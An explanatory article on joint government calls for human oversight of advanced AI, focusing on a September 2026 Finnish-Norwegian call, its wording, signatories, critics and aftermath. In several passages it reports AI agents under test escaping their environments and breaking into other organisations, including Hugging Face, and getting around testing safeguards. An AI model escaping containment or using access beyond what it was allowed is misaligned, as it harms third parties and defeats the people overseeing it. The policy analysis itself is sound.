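# Joint calls by governments for human oversight of advanced AI, and what they achieve

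## What a joint call by governments is, and how to tell whether it worked

A joint call is a public text in which several governments or leaders ask others to act. It usually stays open for more of them to sign. Since 2023 governments have issued a series of joint statements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including joint calls, summit declarations and United Nations resolutions. A common demand in them is that AI stay under human oversight. Finland and Norway launched the best-known recent call on 21 September 2026, with 22 leaders' names on it. The full text is on the President of the Republic of Finland's page *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

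These texts are not binding under international law, and a government that ignores one faces political consequences at most. They may still change a good deal, since states have in the past built treaties on loosely worded declarations, or they may change nothing. It is hard to tell which, because governments change their AI policy for many reasons, and signing a statement is only one of them.

### The kinds of document

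Journalists use the names of these documents loosely. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* calls the September text a call, a statement and a declaration. The documents differ in who signs them, what signers commit to, and who checks afterwards.

| Document | Who signs | What signing commits them to | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Private persons and organisations | A public opinion | Nobody |
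| Joint call | Leaders or governments, with room for later signatures | Public support for requests, many of them addressed to others | Nobody |
| Summit declaration | States at a meeting | Shared views or intentions, without legal force | Nobody formally, though the next summit is an occasion to ask |
| UN General Assembly resolution | No signatures; member states adopt it by vote or consensus | Political support for a recommendation | The UN Secretary-General, if the resolution asks for a report |
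| Treaty | States, which normally ratify it afterwards | Legal duties | Anyone from nobody to an inspectorate or a court |

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is an open letter whose signatories warn that "meaningful human control" will become harder to exert, but they cannot make commitments for any government. The Bletchley Declaration is a summit declaration that 28 governments and the European Union signed in Britain in 2023, according to Computer Weekly. At the follow-up summit in Seoul, the leaders' text, published by the UK government, included sentences that begin "We call for" and "We advocate for", but a state can advocate for something without doing it.

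The initiators of a joint call can write the text first and collect names afterwards, so a state that dislikes a sentence can stay away. Leaders join by endorsement, a public statement of support that doesn't need the parliamentary vote ratification often requires. This makes a call quick to produce, but it also means the signatories are likely to be governments that already agreed, which makes it harder to measure how signing affected them.

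Many UN General Assembly resolutions set out norms in the language of law, as Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) pointed out in *The Concept of Legalization*, although the Assembly has no formal power to legislate. Treaties are binding, but most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. While a treaty is in force, though, an injured state can allege a breach and demand reparation, whereas under a non-binding text it can only complain and apply political pressure. Lawyers presume that a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise, so diplomats who want a non-binding text mark it as one. The states that concluded the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an accord on security and cooperation in Europe, specified that it could not be registered with the UN as a treaty.

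### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues, a group of political scientists and lawyers, proposed three scales for describing how law-like an international text is. Obligation is how strongly the text legally binds the parties. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties give third parties, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rules and settle disputes. Each scale can vary independently of the others.

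Take an invented sentence from an imaginary joint call: "We will work towards independent testing of advanced AI models before their release."

The sentence scores near the bottom on obligation, beside recommendations and guidelines, because "work towards" is an exhortation and the leaders who adopt it have no power to make international law by doing so. It scores at the very bottom on precision because nobody can determine whether a government's conduct complies. A government that held one seminar on testing could claim to be working towards the goal. The sentence scores nothing on delegation because it gives no outside body any authority.

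Now suppose a treaty contained this sentence instead: "Each party shall forbid the release of an advanced AI model until its AI safety institute has had thirty days' access to the model, and an international inspectorate shall publish a yearly report on each party's compliance." (An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks.) Obligation is now high, and precision is much higher, although the parties would still have to define "advanced". Delegation is moderate, because the inspectorate can monitor and publish but cannot punish. If the leaders moved this wording into a joint call and changed "shall" to "should", obligation would fall sharply but precision would stay the same.

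Real texts show such mixtures. The Helsinki Final Act was moderately precise but had no legal force. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer had legal force but was mostly general, and governments added the precise rules two years later in the Montreal Protocol. The law article *The Concept of International Delegation* observes that precision can even reduce delegation, because the more states spell out themselves, the less they leave for a third party to decide.

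Governments often choose the soft end of these scales on purpose. Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that softer forms have significant advantages of their own. Abbott and colleagues find these forms common where states disagree about the norm and guard their autonomy, and both conditions hold for AI. A low score is therefore weak evidence of bad faith or sloppy drafting.

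It is also weak evidence of failure. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left effects out of their definition so that people could use it to ask whether harder law produces more compliance. In their example, drivers normally go 50 miles per hour. A sign reading "drive slowly" may slow them down if they take it to mean ten miles per hour below normal, while a precise limit of 55 would change nothing.

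### Oversight and control

Human oversight means people can observe and assess what an AI system does, and can intervene. Human control is a stronger condition, in which people can direct, correct or stop the system, and it complies. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes the two by timing and purpose. Control operates before or during the system's work to prevent failures, while oversight operates afterwards, or at the level of policy, to detect failures, repair them and create incentives to avoid the next one. Oversight that is supposed to prevent harm needs control as well, because people who notice a problem can do little about it if they can't stop the system.

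Legislators and researchers do not separate "oversight" from "control" this clearly. The EU's AI Act requires "human oversight" that includes the ability to override and reverse a system's outputs, according to the summary in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), and most people would call that control. *The Oversight Game* (2025) quotes a definition from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment for governments, which treats control as oversight plus the ability to adjust or halt a system. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, instead makes meaningful control one of four components of effective oversight, along with knowledge of the system, observation of its actions and timely intervention.

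In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize writers on "loss of control" for often failing to establish what control is. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a society could keep control of its food supply without directing every AI system involved, and could lose control through systems far below superhuman ability. They also treat control as a matter of degree, which fits badly with saying that AI "must remain" under control.

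The vagueness helps governments reach agreement. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026), a study of online communities concerned with AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision), found that the communities meant different things by "human control". Those concerned with deployment used it for limits on what an agent may execute, while more social ones used it for legitimacy, identity and accountability. Heads of government who differ in the same way can still sign the same sentence, but nobody can say later which of them kept to it.

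Drafters seldom explain why they choose "oversight" or "control", but their incentives are fairly clear. A government can deliver oversight through procedures such as appointing inspectors, requiring records and naming a responsible person. Control is a claim about how a system will behave, and Manheim and Homewood think it is far from clear that anyone can ever achieve it robustly for the most advanced models, so a cautious ministry will promise oversight. "Control" suits drafters who want to convey alarm or to name a danger without promising anything about it. The signatories at Bletchley used it to name a danger when they wrote of "unintended issues of control" in the passage on risks that the UK government summarised. The drafters of the September call avoided the choice by writing "direction, oversight and control".

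Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A rule that puts a person in front of a screen could satisfy a call for oversight without reducing the risk.

### What the drafters ask for

The terms "frontier AI model" and "independent evaluation" also recur in the AI texts. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time, so the same declaration covers different models from year to year. Independent evaluation is testing by people who do not work for the developer and who have enough access to judge the model's risks. The access requirement is the harder one to meet, since a tester who can only type questions into a public chatbot learns much less than one who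 can examine the model without its safeguards.

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers a duty or a meeting when a model crosses it. Ministers at Seoul in 2024 took a step towards setting one. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records their agreement that severe risks could come from a model able to give meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons. To turn that into a working threshold, somebody has to decide how much help is "meaningful" and how to measure it. The September call mentions thresholds, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that it specifies none.

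Verification means that outsiders check whether a state or company is doing what it promised. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution he had in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites. In the terms of Abbott and colleagues, a call for verification is a call for more delegation, which is usually the hardest thing to get from a government.

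### Telling whether a text worked

A statement can have effects at five levels, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next.

- Attention: press coverage, speeches, public support from people who did not sign.
- A place on the agenda: officials schedule talks or a parliament holds hearings on the subject.
- A new institution, such as an AI safety institute or a UN panel.
- A new rule or budget: a law, a regulation, money for testing.
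- Changed behaviour by developers: a company delays a release, admits outside testers, or reports an incident that it would have kept quiet.

Only a change in behaviour affects the risk directly. Companies may change their behaviour because they expect a new rule, even if none is made, and a new rule may fail to change what they do.

To credit an effect to a statement one needs the counterfactual, that is, what would have happened had nobody issued it. No one can observe that. Abbott and colleagues conclude that the causal effects of legal form are considerably difficult to identify even for binding agreements, because states comply for many other reasons, among them reputation and the hope that others will reciprocate. Four questions serve as a rough substitute:

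1. Did the change come after the statement?
2. Was it already planned?
3. Did governments or companies outside the statement make the same change?
4. Do officials or documents cite the statement as a reason?

The first two can quickly rule out a claim. In the week before the September call, Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for developing advanced models and Anthropic announced a partnership on independent evaluation. OpenAI published safety proposals on the day of the call. The Straits Times lists all three alongside the leaders' text. None of them can have been a response to the text's publication, although a company that had seen a draft might have acted sooner because of it.

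The third question compares the signatories with governments that did not sign. Neither the United States nor China signed in September. If both introduced the same testing rule as the signatories, a common cause would be a more likely explanation than the statement. This comparison is suggestive at best, because governments choose whether to sign and a statement can also influence a government that refused to sign it.

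Citations of a joint call are easy to find, but their importance is easily overrated. According to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the September call on the day of its launch and repeated its sentence about an international institution almost word for word. This is a clear citation, but it is evidence only of attention. A claim by Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology minister, is harder to assess. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*, she said that other nations founded AI safety institutes after she had announced the first. She gives the order of events but does not show that the other governments had no such plans already, and as the minister responsible she had an interest in the credit. Her claim also concerns Britain's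 announcement of an institute, which is a different possible cause from the declaration that 28 governments signed.

Policy changes that follow the 2026 texts have another obvious possible cause. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, and the company concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, control failed and oversight worked about a week late. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that some of their models had hacked other organisations during tests. The September signatories refer to such episodes in one sentence and name no company. A government that tightens its testing rules in the following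 months may be reacting to the break-ins, the call or both, and the break-ins alone would have been reason enough.

The four questions can also miss real effects, particularly slow ones. Abbott and colleagues observe that non-binding declarations may over time shape what states do and expect of each other, and so prepare the ground for customary law or a treaty. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was openly aspirational; states adopted the binding International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights eighteen years later. Within weeks of a signing, one could expect to find little more than attention and a place on the agenda.

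Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, attacked the September initiative as too slow. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiating a global agreement takes years, while the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing existing European law and the laws against computer intrusion. The counterfactual therefore also has to include what the same officials would otherwise have done with their time. The objection has force if the call displaces enforcement, but a government can do both, so an evaluation should check whether enforcement slackened among the governments that signed.

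## The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models of September 2026

Prime Minister Støre of Norway and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched the call on Monday 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. It is about 240 words long, not counting the names beneath it.

### Where the call came from

According to Anews, Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that the initiative was a response to worries that people in AI companies had expressed about increasingly capable systems. The Finnish-language announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), similarly cites several weeks of warnings about the direction of development from researchers, experts and the heads of the largest American AI companies. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic, said publicly that AI could kill the human race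 by the end of the decade. Days later Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called for slower development, according to The Straits Times.

If those warnings prompted the call, the two offices had about two weeks to write a text and find twenty more signatories. That would explain why the text is short and general, and why most of its ideas had already been proposed. At the G7 summit in June, Altman had asked for an "international forum" to establish accepted standards for testing, provide impartial analysis of risks and give nations a place to cooperate, as Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports. In July Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told a meeting in Geneva that the world needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, in a speech that the United Nations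 published. The international institution proposed in the call roughly combines these two proposals and adds a meeting of states that a model's abilities would trigger.

The June summit is probably also why so much of a text about control is about access. Days before the summit, the Trump administration had ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, and the company took the models offline on 12 June. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, called this a "strictly nationalist" reaction. Other governments had just learned how quickly Washington could cut off their access. The call says that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, and later that countries in all regions should have access to expertise and evaluation.

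### The risks, and the missing request about pace

The Call opens with AI's promise for lives, science and economies, then says that frontier models pose serious risks to safety and security "if not appropriately managed". It gives two reasons. First, it states that capable systems have recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. This is hard to dispute, since the companies had disclosed the incidents themselves. Second, it reports that scientists and executives say development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks.

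The list is narrow, and the call doesn't mention biological weapons, disinformation, unemployment or extinction. Commentary in the Finnish announcement cites Guterres's view that uncontrolled AI is one of three existential risks facing humanity, along with climate change and inequality. The call itself leaves out such language, which made it easier for a government to sign if it worries about hacking but finds talk of extinction overblown.

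The call describes the pace of development as a danger but proposes nothing that would change that pace. The heads of three leading developers had already publicly favoured slowing down, so the governments asked for less on this point than some of the companies they wanted to restrain.

Stubb's launch statement suggests that he left out a slowdown on purpose, though how firmly he rejected one depends on the language. In the Finnish version, people can compete, cooperate or withdraw, and the right choice is to cooperate. In the Norwegian version, quoted in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) for the broadcaster NRK, the third option is to slow development down. The Finnish text therefore reads as a warning against isolation, while the Norwegian text suggests that he had considered a slowdown and preferred another option. Støre came closer to the executives'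 position by saying that the development of the most advanced models must go at a pace that lets people keep control, but he didn't specify that pace or how to tell when it is exceeded.

Another, simpler explanation is that a pause would mainly bind American and Chinese companies, and neither country had signed. The signatories would have been demanding a sacrifice from others, and any of them hoping to build a domestic AI industry would have had a reason not to sign a call for a pause.

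### "Direction, oversight and control"

The central sentence is "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". "Must" is the language of legal duty, but the subject of the sentence is AI, so it does not require any particular government or company to act. The sentence also covers all AI, including spam filters, although the title refers to frontier models. The text never defines "frontier", and the word appears in none of the three numbered requests, so readers have to take the limit to frontier models from the title and opening paragraphs.

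The next sentence says that AI must be developed and used in line with international law. States must already obey international law, so this adds no new duty for them. It may still be useful in arguments about military AI, because the call makes no exception for armed forces.

### The three requests, verb by verb

The signatories "welcome" recent initiatives, without naming any, and "call for" action. No sentence in the call begins with "we will" or "we commit", so the whole text ranks lowest on the scale of obligation that Abbott and colleagues proposed. Some of its verbs are still more demanding than others, and some of its requests are more precise.

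| Who should act | Verb and object | What would count as doing it | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | "develop" safety protocols | A protocol with testing before deployment and outside evaluators | Moderate | Low: evaluators assess risks but cannot block a release |
| Governments and regional organisations | "further develop and coordinate" common standards | Almost any continued work | Very low | None |
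| The same | "strengthen" transparency, with shared reports of serious incidents | A reporting channel that several states use | Low to moderate | None |
| The same | "ensure" access to expertise and trusted evaluation in all regions | Access in every region | Low: a result, with no means or budget | None |
| UN member states | "build on" existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution | A study or a debate | Very low | None now; some if the institution came into being |

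The request to companies is the most precise. Tests should take place before deployment, and developers should give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. An outside observer could check whether a company had published a protocol and whether outsiders had tested a given model before release. The observer could not determine whether the access was "sufficient", and developers and evaluators will often disagree about this.

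The word "mandatory" is odd here. A test is mandatory if somebody with authority requires it, but the call asks companies, not legislators, to bring mandatory testing about. Taken literally, this means each company would impose a rule on itself that it could later repeal. The drafters may have meant that governments should legislate and put the sentence under the wrong heading, or they may have avoided asking governments for a law because some signatories didn't want one. Either way, a government can endorse mandatory testing in this text without promising to require it.

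The call also has a more practical gap, because it spells out testing and evaluation but does not mention containment. The break-ins behind its sentence on incidents, at Hugging Face and elsewhere, happened during tests. More testing before deployment would not by itself have prevented them, and more tests with weak containment could produce more of them. A standard for how securely developers must isolate models during testing would have helped. The call's phrase "transparent safety protocols" is broad enough to include such a standard.

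In the request to governments, "further develop" is the easiest verb to satisfy, because it assumes that the work is already under way and requires only more of it. "Ensure" is the most demanding verb in the call, since it requires a result rather than an effort. But the text names no fund, host or lead country, so nobody in particular is responsible if a country in some region still lacks access to trusted evaluation. The clause on shared incident reports seems the most useful of the three. A group of states could start sharing reports without anybody else's permission, provided they agreed on what makes an incident "serious" and could get the reports from companies.

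The call uses its weakest wording, "explore creating", for its largest proposal, a new institution. The institution would also have modest powers. It would "enable" verification, which might mean only publishing methods for others to use. It would convene states when models cross capability thresholds, but the call doesn't specify who would set the thresholds, who would measure the models or what the states could decide.

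Several retellings made the request sound stronger than it is. cash.ch reported that the institution would set binding standards and carry out inspections. NRK's summary, taken from the news agency NTB, said the institution would summon states that cross the limits, whereas the original says that states would meet when models cross thresholds. Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026) announced an initiative for international control of AI, although the call's central sentence refers to human control. Stubb himself went further than his own text when he encouraged UN members to take action so that such bodies exist. These versions may be useful publicity for the initiative, but they don't accurately describe what 22 people agreed to.

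### Who signed

The official list, on the Finnish president's page, has 22 names: heads of state or government from 17 countries, the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Finland appears twice because both Stubb and its prime minister, Petteri Orpo, signed. All 22 names date from the launch on 21 September, and the page gives no separate joining dates.

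| Region | Countries on the launch list | Some countries absent at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway | Sweden, Lithuania |
| Rest of Europe | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, Netherlands, Spain | Britain, France, Italy, Poland |
| Middle East and Türkiye | Bahrain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | Israel, Saudi Arabia |
| Rest of Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Kazakhstan, Singapore | China, India, Japan, South Korea |
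| Africa | Kenya, South Africa | Egypt, Nigeria |
| Americas | Canada | United States, all of Latin America |

The correct count is thus 20 countries and the European Commission. Published counts vary, apparently because the list names Finland twice and includes the Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries plus the Commission, which matches the list if Finland is counted twice. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that opposes the race to build superintelligence, gives 22 countries, which is the total number of names. The Straits Times gives the right total but calls Singapore the only Asian country involved, which overlooks at least Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the Emirates.

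Reports that "the EU" joined can also mislead. Von der Leyen signed as head of the Commission, and only eight of the 27 member states were signatories at launch: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Her signature may matter more than most because the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but it doesn't commit the other 19 governments.

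The United States and China, whose companies make the most capable models, were not among the signatories at launch. Neither were Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and France, where the developer Mistral is based. Among the signatories, Canada has Cohere and the United Arab Emirates has state-backed laboratories, but neither country's models currently rank among the most capable. The signatories were therefore mostly customers of the companies they addressed.

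Asked on NRK on launch day what a call changes, Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's minister for digitalisation, conceded that one could well ask. He said that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it had, because a few companies in a few countries do the frontier research. This defence is modest, and I think it is hard to fault. A country that cannot regulate a developer's laboratory can try to organise the developer's customers, and it has little to lose by trying.

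The list includes rich and middle-income countries, NATO members and non-members, and governments that disagree about much else. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said he supported the call because the risks cross borders and effective safeguards therefore need international cooperation. He also wanted practical ways to involve more countries. Interest spread, and on 28 October leaders from 31 countries took part in an online meeting about the call, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026), though taking part did not amount to endorsing it.

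### An atomic energy agency for AI

The call itself doesn't mention the International Atomic Energy Agency. Støre's comparison is useful mostly because it shows how much the call leaves undecided.

The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites under agreements with individual states. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration against what they find. If the agency's board concludes that the state has broken its agreement, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. The agency also publishes safety standards and helps countries use nuclear technology for civilian purposes. The institution proposed in the call would also set standards, but its role in verification would be weaker, or at least vaguer, because it would "enable" verification, which falls short of carrying it out. The IAEA has no close equivalent to a meeting of states when a capability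 threshold is crossed, since its usual reason for alarm is a breach by a state rather than a technical advance by a company.

Nuclear inspections would be hard to replicate for AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a container, but a trained model is a file that somebody can copy, and its abilities become known only through tests, which may miss some of them. Nuclear inspectors also deal mainly with governments, while AI inspectors would need access to private companies and their trade secrets. However, the concentration that Micaelsen complained of would help an inspectorate, because inspectors would have few places to visit if only a few companies can build the most capable models.

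The politics of the two cases differ more than the technology does. The United States proposed the atomic agency in President Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the General Assembly, and the Soviet Union eventually joined, so the agency began with the leading nuclear powers as members. Under the bargain that later developed around it, countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections and were promised help with civilian nuclear energy. The call contains both halves of a similar bargain, verification and access, but does not connect them. A stronger proposal might have offered countries access to advanced models or testing facilities in return for accepting common rules, although the signatories have no advanced models to offer.

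Whether the institution should sit inside or outside the UN is also unresolved. The call is addressed to UN member states and includes a request to build on existing international mechanisms. The obvious ones at the UN are the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation* records the August 2025 decision to establish both. A new institution could build on these and still have its own members and budget. Hindustan Times interprets the proposal as a body under the UN framework. At the launch, Stubb spoke of international bodies, in the plural, and neither he nor Støre chose between the options in the launch statements. The comparison with the IAEA also leaves the question open, because the agency reports to the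 UN but is an autonomous organisation with its own statute.

A body inside the UN would have wide legitimacy, but the large powers could obstruct it. A separate body could begin with twenty or thirty willing countries, but would then have few frontier developers to verify. The Call's vague wording let supporters of both designs sign, and any actual proposal will disappoint some of them.

### Guterres's welcome and the critics

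Guterres's welcome on launch day was the call's most prominent endorsement from a non-signatory. He repeated the sentence about an institution and, according to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, also welcomed the Scientific Panel's first thematic brief and invited outside experts, including people in frontier laboratories and safety institutes, to contribute to the panel's work. The panel had warned the same day that current safeguards were "unravelling". On the Tuesday, in his farewell address to world leaders, Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, the subject that the call had avoided. His support connects the initiative to existing UN work, but he is about to leave office, so others will have to advance the initiative.

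Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch wanted governments to enforce existing law now rather than wait years for a treaty. He also disputed the diagnosis, arguing that politicians are losing control over the companies rather than the technology. He thought the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would quickly end the irresponsible behaviour. He welcomed the aim of averting dangers to society.

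This criticism applies most to the Commission, which signed the call and has enforcement powers of its own. Most other signatories, such as Kenya and Iceland, can do little to an American executive. Laws against computer intrusion also usually require that somebody intended the intrusion, which is hard to show when an AI agent left its test environment against its developer's wishes. Enforcement also depends on authorities hearing about incidents, and the call asks governments to share reports of them. But these limits don't justify waiting for an institution where authorities can already enforce the law. Spielkamp's proposal would probably change company behaviour faster than anything in the call, if prosecutors and regulators could win their cases.

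The Future of Life Institute thought the week's statements did not match the urgency of the situation. Its president, Aguirre, welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination and listed what he thinks every country must do immediately. Companies would need a licence before developing a system and again before releasing it. They would be liable for harm, and executives would face criminal liability if the harm is significant. Countries would halt development of the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Companies that couldn't meet basic safety requirements would lose access to the market.

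The licence before release is the only proposal that resembles anything in the call, which includes testing before deployment. The licence is much stronger because a regulator could refuse it. The call does not mention liability, market access or self-improvement. On 28 September Mark Brakel, the institute's policy director, replied directly to the call under a headline urging pressure on companies to limit self-improvement immediately.

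In the drafters' defence, a call that included Aguirre's list would almost certainly have had fewer signatories, and a halt would need the agreement of the countries that host the developers. This defence holds for the halt but is much weaker for market access. Germany, Canada, Spain, Australia and the other signatories together form a sizeable market, and they could make outside testing a condition of sale without asking Washington or Beijing. Some of them may fear losing the best models, a fear that the June restrictions had made concrete. But the signatories had a way to put pressure on developers and chose not to mention it, and Aguirre's complaint about practical solutions is right to that extent.

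El Balad notes that the document does not explain why the United States and China are absent. The day after the launch, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's statement. The American and Chinese governments were still discussing AI safety with each other, and senior officials had met on 20 September and pledged further talks. Other governments probably stayed out for different reasons. Stanciuc reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. He may not have wanted to join someone else's first. Macron pressed for stronger controls at the UN. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes a separate declaration made in Paris in November by six governments, including France, Finland and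 Norway.

The absence of the United States and China matters more for some of the call's requests than for others. Companies can open their models to evaluators without their government's signature, and some of their leaders seemed willing. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council on 23 September that they wanted common standards for testing and better disclosure of incidents, which is close to what the call asks. That willingness is enough to start with, though it can fade when a competitor is about to release a better model. Signatories can also share incident reports among themselves, but they would depend on developers abroad for most of the content. An institution that verifies frontier models would need access to laboratories and data centres that are mostly in the United States and China, and more endorsements from other countries would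 not provide that access.

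## What governments did after the September call

In the ten weeks after the September call was launched, the largest steps on AI safety came from governments whose leaders were not among the 22 names on it. The United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. France collected signatures for a text of its own. Britain made human control of AI the main aim of its coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

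That does not make the call a failure, because it was meant to move governments that had stayed out. In a joint interview with Støre for Politico at the launch, Stubb hoped for momentum that would bring more countries into line, according to Enikos.gr's Greek account, *AI*. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Støre would welcome the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency taking up the matter, since those groups are more focused than the UN. A change of policy in London or Paris could therefore be the call's biggest success, but only if the change can be linked to the call.

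| Date in 2026 | What happened | On the September list at launch? | Highest level of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September | The United States announced an AI incident channel and a dialogue with China | Neither country | A place on the agenda, or an institution if officials use the channel |
| 28 October | Leaders from 31 countries met online about the call | Finland and Norway, as initiators | A place on the agenda |
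| 9 November | Governments and companies signed the Paris Call | Canada, Finland and Norway, but not France | A place on the agenda |
| By 30 November | Britain budgeted £500 million for AI testing, cyber defence and related work | No | A budget |
| 30 November | Burnham set out four guardrails and created a cabinet committee on AI | No | A new institution |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training a new model | A company | Changed behaviour |
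| 1 December | EU ministers discussed a global agreement | Estonia and Germany, but not Hungary, France or Poland | A place on the agenda |

### Washington and Beijing

Trump's best-known statement on the subject came before the call. In a social media post in September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added that the country had one. The Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV dates the post only to September, but Axios had covered it by 14 September, a week before the call was launched in New York. When Trump rejected international governance of AI on 22 September, he was repeating a position that the call had not visibly changed.

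Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, is a harder case. Stubb and Støre launched the call three days before Trump was to receive Xi in Washington. Stubb told Politico that some kind of guardrails would be in both countries' interest. On 25 September the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day, according to The Express Tribune. The two sides planned another exchange by November.

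The call came before the summit and so could have influenced it, but there is little other evidence that it did. American and Chinese officials had already met on 20 September, the day before the launch, and promised further talks. Officials usually prepare a meeting of two presidents weeks ahead, and four days is very little time to add an item because twenty smaller countries want it. Stubb's remark is evidence only that he hoped to influence the summit.

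Apart from anything Finland and Norway had written, both governments had had a good reason to want a direct line since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. If an American company's agents did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would want to find out within hours whether it was an accident or an attack, and a direct line would help.

The channel overlaps with the call's request for shared reporting of serious incidents, but it connects only two governments, while the call asked for reporting that Kenya or Latvia could also use. If the channel works, it could make the proposed international institution less likely, because the two countries that host the leading developers would not need a larger body to learn what each other's companies had done.

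On 29 September Trump also signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The United States had not joined the call, but within eight days of the launch it had taken a step close to what the call asked of companies, which suggests that the accord and the call had a common cause.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November Macron brought together about fifty participants, in Paris and by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, along with officials of the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, also took part, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*.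 The meeting ended with the Paris Call for the safety of artificial intelligence, which is open to further signatures.

The main difference from the September text is that companies signed it too. In September governments asked developers to act. In Paris developers made promises of their own:

- to inform the public about their systems' abilities, limits and known risks
- to help qualified independent experts evaluate the systems
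- to build in ways of interrupting a system while it runs
- to strengthen their internal oversight

The promise about interruption concerns control in the strict sense. The September call listed this kind of control as a principle but included no request for it.

Governments also promised to set up secure, confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of reprisals. Such channels would have been useful in September, when Anthropic researchers warned the world on social media. Governments also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Aguirre had asked for liability rules in September.

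Governments, developers and researchers agreed to set up a common evaluation framework, using the work of an existing international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. The evaluations are to focus on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on loss of control, so the Paris text covers more risks than the September one. Signatories would publish the results that aren't sensitive, in standard formats, and collect them in a public repository. In a year's time, anyone will be able to check whether the repository exists and which companies' models are in it.

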